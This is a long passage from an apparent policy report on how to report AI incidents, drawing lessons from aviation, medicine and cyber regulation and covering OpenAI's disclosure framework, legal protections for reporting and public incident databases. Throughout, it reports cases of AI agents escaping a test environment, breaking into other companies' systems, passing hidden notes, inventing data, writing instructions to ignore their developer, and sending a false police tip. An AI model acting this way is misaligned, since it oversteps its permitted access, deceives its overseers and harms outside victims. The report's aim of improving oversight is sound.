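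Suppose a pilot descends below her assigned altitude because a chart is confusing, and corrects the mistake before she comes near another aircraft. She sends NASA a report, online or by post, with her name and contact details in a separate section. At least two analysts with aviation experience read it, normally within three working days. If the chart could mislead other pilots, NASA sends an alert without her name to the FAA or whoever else can correct the chart, but it cannot order them to do so.

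An analyst may call the pilot to fill in gaps. NASA returns the section of the form with her name, stamped with the date, as proof that she reported. It then removes anything else that could identify her, destroys the original and may add the account to a public database. NASA also prints instructive cases in a monthly newsletter, so other pilots can learn about the chart without knowing who misread it.

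The pilot benefits in two ways. FAA rules bar the agency from using her report against her. If the FAA learns of the mistake by another route, such as radar records, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
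- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She sent her report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have done.

NASA does not keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential. It passes information about accidents, with names attached, to crash investigators and the FAA. It sends information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, so a pilot who flew drunk could not protect himself by reporting it to NASA. These exclusions keep confidential reporting acceptable to the public, and the system loses little information because investigators normally learn of a crash anyway.

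ASRS had received more than two million reports by 2023, and it is only one of several channels. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups, such as dispatchers, mechanics and airport staff. The overlap is useful. A study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife estimated that 91% were reaching the FAA's database, with at least 10 systems besides the main one contributing. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also submitted.

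The Federal Railroad Administration set up a system for reporting close calls on American railways, modelled on ASRS and also run by NASA, but it was much less successful. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to figures that Wei and Heim cite, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient is apparently not enough if employers can decide whether their staff may take part. The FAA had also involved the industry early in designing ASRS, which gave airlines and unions a reason to support it.

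### Why crash investigators have no power to punish

When an aircraft crashes, the operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. The NTSB establishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can run its own enforcement case. This separation allows the NTSB to criticise the FAA, which may have approved the faulty part or failed to inspect the airline.

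The NTSB relies on the companies involved for much of its technical knowledge. It can invite the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to send experts, who help examine the evidence, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers. Companies accept partly because this gives them early access to the facts. The NTSB controls what they may disclose and writes the conclusions. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from one investigation after the company discussed unreleased details with journalists. Federal law keeps the NTSB's report out of lawsuits for damages, although the facts behind it can still be presented in court.

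METR's investigation at OpenAI also drew on company expertise and had outsiders write the report, but OpenAI controlled the scope, access to records and the release of non-public information. An AI investigator modelled on the NTSB would control all three itself and could legally compel the company to hand over records.

### What hospitals show about near misses

Near misses are valuable because they are common and people can learn from them without anyone being hurt. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, Mansouri and colleagues (2016) found that 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Recording only major harm would have left out more than 99% of these incidents.

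These figures describe what staff reported, which may differ greatly from what happened. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only about 14% of the harm suffered by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people. Staff often did not recognise an event as something they should report. Nurses may also more readily report a wrong dose they caught in time than one that injured somebody. The share of harmless events among reports could therefore be higher or lower than the true share.

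People who argue for reporting near misses often cite a ratio of 300 near misses for every injury. Wei and Heim cite Shojania and colleagues (2001) for an estimate that near misses in medicine are up to 300 times as common as harm. The ratio is much older and comes from factories. Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at the Travelers Insurance Company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that among 330 similar accidents, 300 would cause no injury, 29 would cause minor injuries and one would cause a major injury. Later safety managers drew this as a triangle, with the harmless events at the base.

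Nobody can check Heinrich's calculation, because the records behind it have not survived. It is also unclear how an insurer could have counted so many events that led to no claim. Later studies produced other ratios, such as the 600 near misses for each serious injury in Frank Bird's 1969 analysis of industrial accidents. The ratio should vary with the danger, since a fall from a roof is far more likely to kill than a fall on a pavement. Mansouri's figures give between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one, or more than 80 for each case of major harm. Neither ratio is close enough to Heinrich's 300 to support a universal rule.

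The more important dispute is about whether minor and serious accidents have the same causes. Heinrich's followers inferred that preventing minor accidents would prevent serious ones in proportion. That works when the cause is the same, as when similar labels on two drugs lead to a hundred harmless mix-ups and then a fatal one. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele have argued that serious injuries often have different causes, so a factory can cut its minor accidents for years and still have an explosion.

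The agents' takeover of OpenAI's package store on 5 July 2026 and the break-in at Hugging Face days later had largely the same cause, and a proper response to the first would probably have prevented the second. Studying twenty visa applications, in contrast, would teach an agency little about how a thief might steal a model's weights. An agency should therefore choose which near misses to study by how bad the outcome could have been. If it simply counted them and treated a falling count as proof of safety, it would also reward companies for reporting less.

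Experience in medicine also suggests that relying on voluntary reporting is risky. According to one analysis cited by Wei and Heim, mandatory reports from manufacturers make up about 90% of those in MedWatch, the US drug regulator's reporting system. Reports from others still matter. A study of one emergency department found that doctors and nurses identified most new incidents, but patients and their families noticed some that staff had missed.

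### How cyber reporting became fragmented

Cybersecurity has many mandatory reporting rules but little coordination among them. Healey quotes a 2023 count by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of 22 federal agencies with 13 forms between them. Each regulator wrote a sensible rule for its own industry, but no official designed the overall system, and companies in several industries had to follow the rules for each.

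In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a newer count. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) identified 48 regulations from 27 agencies that require private organisations to report cyber incidents. This does not prove that the problem has grown since 2023, because GAO searched for regulations by keyword and made its own judgements about what to include. Financial companies face the most, with 15 of these regulations from eight agencies. The rules differ on what counts as an incident, when the reporting period begins and what the report must contain.

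A panel of industry representatives described the effect in GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026), from the same series. One participant's industry already had to notify its regulator within an hour and expected to owe CISA a second report within 72 hours. Another said, "We want to spend time responding to an incident instead of checking boxes". The complaint is credible, even though companies have an interest in fewer rules, because the people who understand an intrusion best are usually the ones trying to stop it, and small organisations may have nobody else to fill in the forms.

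In 2023 DHS made eight recommendations for reducing duplicate reporting, including a model definition of a reportable incident and standard deadlines. GAO found that by May 2026 DHS had not reported on their progress. A forum where regulators were supposed to coordinate had been inactive since late 2024. An agency that has built its forms and rules around one definition has little reason to change them to help companies that also report elsewhere.

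Mandatory cyber reporting has nevertheless done some good. A study by Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that state laws requiring companies to report breaches to the attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Fear of having to report may have made companies more careful. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies there did not report thefts even when the intruder had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. California leaves a similar gap by requiring developers to report stolen model weights only if someone is injured.

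### CIRCIA and its unfinished rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 to give the federal government one source of information on cyberattacks across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include energy, banking and healthcare. No single federal law had previously covered them all, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is supposed to use the reports to provide help, find patterns and send other organisations anonymised warnings.

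CIRCIA will require organisations to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The shorter deadline makes sense because a company knows at once that it has paid, but needs time to work out whether an intrusion is serious enough to report. Investigators also have a better chance of tracing the money if they hear quickly.

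The proposed rule would also require organisations to keep logs and other evidence for two years (Poireault, 2026, *US*). CISA could subpoena an organisation that failed to report, and the Justice Department could take it to court. The report itself would be exempt from public records requests, and agencies could not use it as evidence in enforcement actions, but these protections would not cover the facts of the incident.

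None of these duties applies yet, because Congress left CISA to define who must report and which incidents qualify. CISA published its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, in April 2024. Many public commenters asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a better fit with other agencies' rules. CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule and then aimed for May 2026. It cancelled public meetings planned for March and April when its funding lapsed, postponed the discussions until June, and set a new target of September.

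CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, and it was still under review on 10 November, Mascellino reported. Such reviews can last 90 days, and officials can extend them. A rule this expensive must then normally wait 60 days after publication to take effect, so companies are unlikely to have to report before 2027, about five years after Congress acted. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

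The final text of the CIRCIA rule is not public. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October that nobody outside government knew how far CISA had changed its proposal. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said in September that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA intends to explore ways for financial companies to satisfy two regulators with a single report, according to GAO. If other agencies refuse to accept CISA's form, CIRCIA will add another form for companies to file.

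Even if the CIRCIA rule had been final, it would have helped little in the Hugging Face case, because it requires reports from the organisation that suffers an incident. Hugging Face, if the rule covered it, would have had to describe an intruder it could not identify. OpenAI would not have had to report that it was the source of the attack, although it might have had to report the damage to its own systems.

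### Which lessons carry over to AI

Keeping the people who learn from a report separate from those who punish its author is the practice that carries over best to AI, though it is harder to arrange than it looks. NIST is the obvious candidate for NASA's role because it writes standards and does not regulate developers. But its parent, the Commerce Department, used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 and would gain power to suspend models under the FRONTIER Act. CISA will have subpoena power once its rule takes effect. Either agency could receive urgent mandatory notices, but for confidential accounts of mistakes, an independent research centre with a legal duty to delete names would be closer to NASA's position.

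NASA's method of protecting people by removing their names would be harder to apply to AI, because there are so few frontier developers. An unnamed pilot could be any of several hundred thousand. If an unnamed developer had reported that its agents passed notes through a package store during a hacking test, rivals would have identified OpenAI as soon as they compared the report with the news. Removing the company's name would still help with minor incidents of a kind that several developers have had. For a major incident, the company will have to rely on legal limits on how others may use its report.

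An individual employee's identity is easier to conceal than a company's, but AI reporting laws have focused more on companies. ASRS takes reports directly from the person who made or saw the mistake. A confidential outside channel might have picked up the warning signs that a team inside OpenAI saw in May. The engineers would have needed a different kind of protection from the one pilots get, because they have no federal licence to lose and would worry more about their employer.

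Participation is easier to achieve when there are few companies. The rail system failed to attract hundreds of firms, whereas six or seven developers could cover most frontier AI development, although each refusal would leave a larger gap. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would cooperate as airlines did, because they compete fiercely and disclose little about their models. Unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Airlines also know that a rival's crash frightens their own passengers. AI developers may come to see one another's failures as a similar threat, but they could equally hope to win the customers a rival loses.

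The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a crash investigation, and its findings remain useful because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. An AI model may be obsolete before a report of that kind appears. The lessons most likely to last concern the systems and practices around the model, such as the network connections of a test environment or the way staff handle alerts. Investigators could publish these lessons within weeks and explain the model's behaviour later. The NTSB already does something similar when it issues a preliminary report about a month after a crash, giving facts but no cause.

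Unclear causes are a reason to preserve more evidence. Crash investigators can usually recover a flight recorder and examine an identical aircraft, but an AI developer may be unable to make an agent repeat what it did. It would therefore be useful to copy the aviation rule that operators must leave wreckage alone until investigators release it. Investigators should also be free to conclude that they do not know the cause, because they will guess if they have to name one by a deadline.

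The main lesson from CIRCIA is that leaving both the definitions and the scope to a later rule delays reporting. Because Congress did this, no reporting duty could take effect until an agency had finished debating the rule with 16 industries. A federal AI law could instead impose a narrow duty immediately, covering for example any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into someone else's system, and let an agency expand it later. Congress should also require agencies to accept one another's forms from the start. A large American developer will soon owe reports to three states and the EU, with voluntary channels at three federal agencies and a White House process on the way. The three states use almost the same definition, unlike the cyber regulators.

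### Whether broad duties would flood the agencies

Experience in other industries gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's warning that a broad duty would bury serious reports. Wei and Heim accept that a threshold can be too low and that complaints about a product can overwhelm a system meant for safety reports. A company afraid of penalties may report everything, because filing a pointless report is less of a burden than being penalized for a missing one. AI developers could over-report on a very large scale. The first scan in Anthropic's search of its past records flagged millions of transcripts, almost all of them harmless.

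CISA's estimates for CIRCIA suggest that even a very broad reporting duty can produce a manageable number of reports. The proposed rule would cover 316,244 organisations, which CISA expected to file 210,525 reports by the end of 2033, according to CRN's *CISA*. If reporting had begun in 2026, that would have averaged about 26,000 reports a year, or 72 a day. ASRS has averaged more than 40,000 a year since it opened, and NASA copes because its analysts read every report briefly and study only some in depth.

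Using incident reports is harder than receiving them. The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA*, a briefing for members of Congress, puts the cost of the rule at about $2.6 billion over 11 years and raises the question of whether CISA can turn the reports into useful intelligence. The same question would apply to an AI agency, even with far fewer reports, because a single case can produce more material than people can read, as METR found at OpenAI. Having too few people who can understand a serious case is therefore a bigger danger than receiving too many minor ones.

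Narrowing the duty to report can reduce the number of reports, but it does not prevent vague ones, because a company can describe a grave incident as vaguely as a trivial one. A first notice should ask only for facts the company already has, such as what the agent did, whose systems it touched and whether it has stopped. The agency could then demand more in the few cases that deserve it. It should also tell companies what it learned, as NASA does, since engineers who never hear back will put less effort into the next report.

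Minor events do not need individual reports. A developer could send a quarterly total of the times its agents exceeded their limits without affecting anyone outside the company, with a paragraph on any new kind of behaviour. It would report separately, within days, any entry into another organisation's system and any near miss that could have led to serious harm. Companies would still disagree about which near misses meet that description, and some would choose the interpretation that let them put an event in the quarterly total. An agency with the power to inspect a sample of the underlying records could catch them.

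## Sharing failures between companies, and legal protection for those who report

A developer can learn from a rival's failure without waiting for a government to collect reports and send out warnings, if the rival is willing to share it. The Frontier Model Forum runs a confidential exchange among its member companies, and OpenAI publishes accounts of its own models' misbehaviour. Both are voluntary, and in both, companies admit mistakes that could later cost them money in court.

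### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's six members, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed their agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in frontier models, such as jailbreaks, or data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the material a model learns from
- threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them, including who the attackers are and how they work
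- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, and acting autonomously

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn from shared information only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company that hears about a flaw in a rival's model can check its own models for it, but can't use the information to win over the rival's customers.

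So far only the Forum's members have taken part in the exchange, which leaves out xAI and testing contractors such as Irregular. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

Little is publicly known about how members have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that they exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't say how many reports members shared or give an example of one member avoiding a failure because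 another had warned it. Confidentiality explains the lack of examples, but the Forum could publish yearly totals without exposing any member.

The agreement fits attacks on models better than control incidents. A model's tendency to exceed its limits might count under it as a weakness or as a worrying degree of autonomy. But the open internet connection in Irregular's test environment was not a flaw in any model, and the visa applications involved neither an attacker nor large-scale harm.

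In the summer of 2026, a public announcement seems to have achieved more than the private channel, since Anthropic found its first three intrusions only after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had identified its agents only a day before that announcement, so it had almost no time to warn the other members first. But its staff had seen agents passing notes through the package store in May, and a warning then could have prompted other developers to check their own test environments. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it shared that observation with them.

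### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standards.

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the process works. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then review it and put it on one of three tracks:

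| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving other organisations | Longer |

The criteria leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. It intends to favour disclosure even when it is unsure how significant a case is, and it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and it may withhold details for legal or security reasons or to give somebody time to fix a flaw. Employees who want a case published and are overruled can take it to senior leaders.

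OpenAI released six cases with the framework. In one, a model that could not find company earnings data searched code on GitHub for leaked access keys, then tried to use disposable email accounts, and finally invented the figures. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. California's law probably would not have required a report on any of the six cases, so the framework reveals failures that existing reporting duties do not cover.

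By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Other developers, including those outside the Forum, can search their own records for similar behaviour.

The targets limit only part of the delay, because a case is assigned a track only after someone has noticed, flagged and reviewed it. One of the first six cases concerned models that had uploaded files to public websites in October 2025 and again in January. The October upload became publicly known about eleven months later.

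Cases involving other organisations can take longest, although delay can do the most harm in those cases. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the Medicare breach six days before it published the framework, and left the breach out of the first six cases. That was sensible while the agency was still dealing with the flaw in its server. But the framework governs what OpenAI tells the public, and there should be a separate, much shorter deadline for notifying the victim.

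### Why companies hold back

A company that publishes 19 failures can look more dangerous than a rival that publishes none, even if the rival has simply searched less. Publishing failures therefore carries a commercial risk as well as legal ones.

A candid incident report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, often including internal reports. Suppose an AI agent corrupts a hospital's records, and the developer writes in its report that engineers had seen similar behaviour two months earlier. The hospital's lawyers could use that sentence to argue that the developer should have foreseen the damage.

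Companies therefore often have lawyers commission the investigation, so that they can treat the report as confidential legal work. This protection can fail, and a company may lose it by showing the report to a rival. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them the security firm Mandiant's report on the breach. Companies that know of such cases may ask their investigators to write down as little as possible.

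Trade secrets also make sharing difficult, because the law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it. To explain why a model continued attacking a real company, a developer may have to describe how it trained the model, which is what its competitors would most like to know. A confidentiality agreement can preserve the legal protection, but a rival's engineers will still remember what they read. Developers can often share the useful lesson without revealing the secret. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it had given full credit to an agent that copied software the agent was supposed to recreate. Other developers can look for that mistake without knowing the rest of OpenAI's training method.

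Competition law forbids rivals to make agreements that restrict competition, and courts can treat exchanges of commercial information as evidence of such an agreement. Sharing a jailbreak carries little risk, since it reveals nothing about prices. In 2014 the US competition authorities took a similar view of properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information. The risk grows when a conversation about a failure turns into one about release dates. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a temporary pause in developing new frontier models, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Other executives warned that a slowdown could entrench the leading companies, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). The Forum's narrow list of subjects gives members a reason to end a discussion that has moved on to their business plans.

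Technical details can also help attackers. A jailbreak works for anybody who reads it until the developer blocks it, and it may work on other companies' models. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in Artifactory, which many other companies use, so publishing the method before JFrog fixed the flaws would have put those companies at risk. This risk justifies sending the details privately or publishing them later, but it seldom justifies hiding that an incident happened.

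Incident records may contain private information about people who had nothing to do with the incident. An agent's transcript can include a customer's documents or data taken from a victim, and removing names may not be enough if a medical history or contract still identifies the person. A description of what the agent did is safer to share than the transcript, but less useful to an engineer trying to find out why the agent did it.

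Governments have trouble sharing what they know with companies. Suppose the NSA learns from intercepted messages that a foreign state can make a company's AI agents leak files. The NSA can give classified details only to people with a security clearance and a need to know, and the engineer who could fix the flaw may have no clearance. The agency can write an unclassified version that leaves out its source, but this takes time and may remove the detail the engineer needs.

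The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. Under New York's law, for example, the 72-hour deadline runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and a message to other Forum members could prove that a company already held that belief. The concern is fair, but lawmakers should not exempt incidents that a company has discussed with its rivals, because a developer could then avoid telling the government about an incident by telling its competitors first. The duty to report should depend on the incident itself, whether or not the company has shared it.

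### What existing American law protects

The main American protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015 but separate from the agency CISA. It lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and with one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025).

The law covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning information that describes or identifies a threat to a computer system, and "defensive measures" against such threats. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* lists safeguards on liability, disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of the information. APPA, which represents publicly owned electricity companies, adds that the law gives some protection from competition claims. It therefore deals with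 several of the obstacles to sharing, but only for information of the right kind. Applied to the failures of 2026, the definitions would probably work like this:

| Information a developer might share | Whether the 2015 law covers it |
|---|---|
| The servers and accounts an escaped agent used to attack another company | Probably |
| A flaw in a package store that let agents out of a test | Probably |
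| A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon | Unclear, because it may threaten no computer system |
| How training encouraged a model to ignore its limits | Probably not |
| A false tip that a model sent through a public web form | No |

The law only prevents people from suing a company for sharing covered information, so a victim can still sue over the incident itself. Hugging Face could still have brought a claim against OpenAI for the break-in, even if OpenAI had freely shared the technical traces.

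The law has also become unreliable. Congress passed it for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), Congress revived it in November 2025, let it lapse again for several days after 30 January 2026, and then renewed it until the end of September 2026. The law firm adds that companies making long-term plans find it hard to know whether they can rely on the protections.

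A further stopgap kept the protections in place until 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. On 8 December, three days before they were due to expire, the House introduced a short-term spending bill that would extend them again, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

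Banks, utilities and other industries want the cyber information-sharing law extended to 2035, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which may make a longer renewal easier.

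Renewing the law without changing it would leave information about misbehaving models unprotected. Congress could close this gap by adding control incidents and near misses to the information the law protects. A group that the White House announced in July 2026 to bring AI developers together with providers of essential services also leaves out misbehaving models. Its subject is cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

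### How a safe harbour would work

A safe harbour, such as the trial scheme that GovAI recommends, would go further than the 2015 law by limiting the penalties for the incident itself. The government could promise not to use the company's report as evidence, or it could reduce or waive the company's fine. American pilots who report their own mistakes get both protections.

Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has broken into a hospital's booking system. To qualify for legal protection, the developer might have to warn the hospital within a day, notify an authority within three days, preserve its records, and later show that it had fixed the cause. In return, the authority would not fine it for the break-in, and nobody suing the developer could use the report in court. The hospital could still sue and prove its case with its own logs and the developer's other records. The developer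 would lose its protection if investigators later found that managers had known about the break-in for two months before reporting it.

The protection should exclude deliberate wrongdoing, misleading reports and any repeat of a failure the company had promised to fix. It should also leave regulators free to order a company to stop a dangerous model, because such an order is meant to prevent further harm.

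The main objection is that a safe harbour shields negligence. A developer could save money by isolating its tests badly, report each break-in promptly and never pay a fine. Thallam's argument that the failures of 2026 came from ignoring old cybersecurity standards strengthens this objection, because a company that ignores well-known precautions has a weak excuse. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout complains more broadly that AI companies have asked for a regulator that deals only with AI, federal action to override state laws, and immunity from laws against collusion. Critics who think the industry is escaping ordinary law could see a safe harbour as another exemption.

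Protecting the report but not the company answers much of the objection. Regulators could still use a careless developer's network logs and contracts to punish it, and victims could still claim compensation. Companies would be less eager to report than if they were promised no fine, so a government might also reduce the fine for a first failure that did little harm.

Either version would do little without a penalty for companies that don't report failures. These companies currently risk little under federal law, so a promise of leniency gives them only a weak reason to come forward.

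*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a way to encourage candour about failures with less reliance on regulators. Frontier developers would insure one another through a jointly owned company, which would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Because each member could lose money from the others' failures, each would have a reason to insist on thorough reviews. The reviews would still need protection from lawsuits, and companies outside the pool would learn little unless the insurer published its findings.

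### The White House request to limit liability

The Super Intelligence Force discussed legal protection on 12 November 2026, but accounts differ on whom it meant to protect. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that officials considered how to encourage critical infrastructure providers to describe attacks without fearing legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which draws on Reuters, mentions operators in banking, energy and emergency services. These organisations would mostly be reporting as victims.

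Emergent, a software company that publishes news on its website, instead reported that the task force had asked agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they disclose critical incidents. It called this a reversal of the task force's October threats. Reuters's account is more reliable, especially since Emergent also gives the wrong date for the meeting. If the offer was for organisations that suffer attacks, the task force may not have softened its October demand on AI developers at all.

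The White House followed up in writing on 7 December, telling agencies to "immediately review" their policies on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, cites a Bloomberg report that agencies should propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring, including for incidents that companies have no duty to disclose. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported.

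The memo gives AI developers little certainty. A developer could argue that the policy covers an agent's break-in, because that is a cybersecurity incident, but it would be much harder to argue that it covers the visa applications or the false police tip. No company gains protection until an agency changes its own rules or enforcement policy. Even then, a federal agency cannot waive a victim's right to sue or stop a state investigation such as California's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

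The memo relies on voluntary reports, but the task force demanded immediate disclosure in October. Emil Michael's reporting process could reconcile the two by specifying which control incidents developers must report and what protection they receive for doing so.

### People who report from inside

Employees may know about a failure long before their company decides what to disclose. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May is one example. Legal protection for companies does not help an engineer who fears being fired for raising such a problem.

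California's SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But an engineer worried about a false police tip would struggle to describe it as a catastrophic risk, and the list of recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR.

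That omission matters because of a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026, about three weeks after publishing its disclosure framework, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

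The three researchers reject that explanation and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although dealing with METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also worried that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals was discouraging colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without knowing what information the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. A developer has good reasons to control some information, such as unfixed security flaws or a victim's data, and a well-meaning employee can mishandle it. But an outside evaluator learns much of what it knows by talking to staff. If employees think they could be fired for a badly judged message to METR, they will tell it less, whatever the reason for these dismissals.

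OpenAI's framework offers limited reassurance because an employee's last appeal is to the company's senior leaders. An independent body that could hear such appeals in confidence would help, if it had lawful access to sensitive material. Developers and evaluators could also agree before an investigation which employees may speak freely, which subjects are off limits, and who decides whether someone broke the rules.

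## Public incident databases and failures outside the large developers

Victims, journalists and researchers often publicise an AI failure before the company behind it does. Two international collections turn their accounts into searchable records. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which relies on public submissions and human editors, while the OECD's monitor uses software to process news reports. Both include failures at firms that laws on frontier developers do not cover, but governments cannot use either to determine how common such failures are.

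### How the collections choose events

Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database as a spreadsheet in 2018. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), his presentation to NIST's May workshop, he put its size at 6,173 reports. Each report is a source, such as a news story or a court filing, and several reports can support one incident record. By mid-November the incident records on the database's front page had reached number 1,828, though the true total may be a little lower because editors retire duplicates.

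Editors judge each submission by a five-question test, which Atherton and McGregor set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026):

- Did a specific event happen?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even without knowing the exact model?
- Did that system help to cause the event?
- Did the event do harm, or come credibly close?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

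To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If ordinary access controls fail and expose data that a company collected for an AI project, the leak does not qualify. Editors also normally leave out forecasts, routine outages and errors confined to testing.

An event counts as a near harm only if something independent of the AI system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the event is a near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably count, because the police website's spam filter stopped it. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's package store probably would not have counted by itself, because its effects stayed inside the company.

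The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* works on a much larger scale. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its software retrieves news events with AI-related tags from a service called Event Registry. Language models then read a summary of each event and label it an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. The monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026, up from about 18,935 around 10 November, an increase of nearly 30 a day. The AI Incident Database added fewer than two a day between May and July.

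Much of the difference comes from what the monitor accepts. The hazards it listed in early December included warnings about AI from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and from an investor in Anthropic. It also listed a fall in the price of Bitcoin, caused partly by investors' fears about AI and encryption, twice under different headlines.

The labels can also conflict with the OECD's own definition of an incident, which requires actual harm. In one case, a scammer used AI-generated images to ask an 81-year-old man in Taiwan for money, and bank staff and police intervened before he lost any. The monitor labelled this an incident. Atherton and McGregor give a very similar case, in which a bank employee stops a transfer, as an example of a near harm.

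### From a news story to a record

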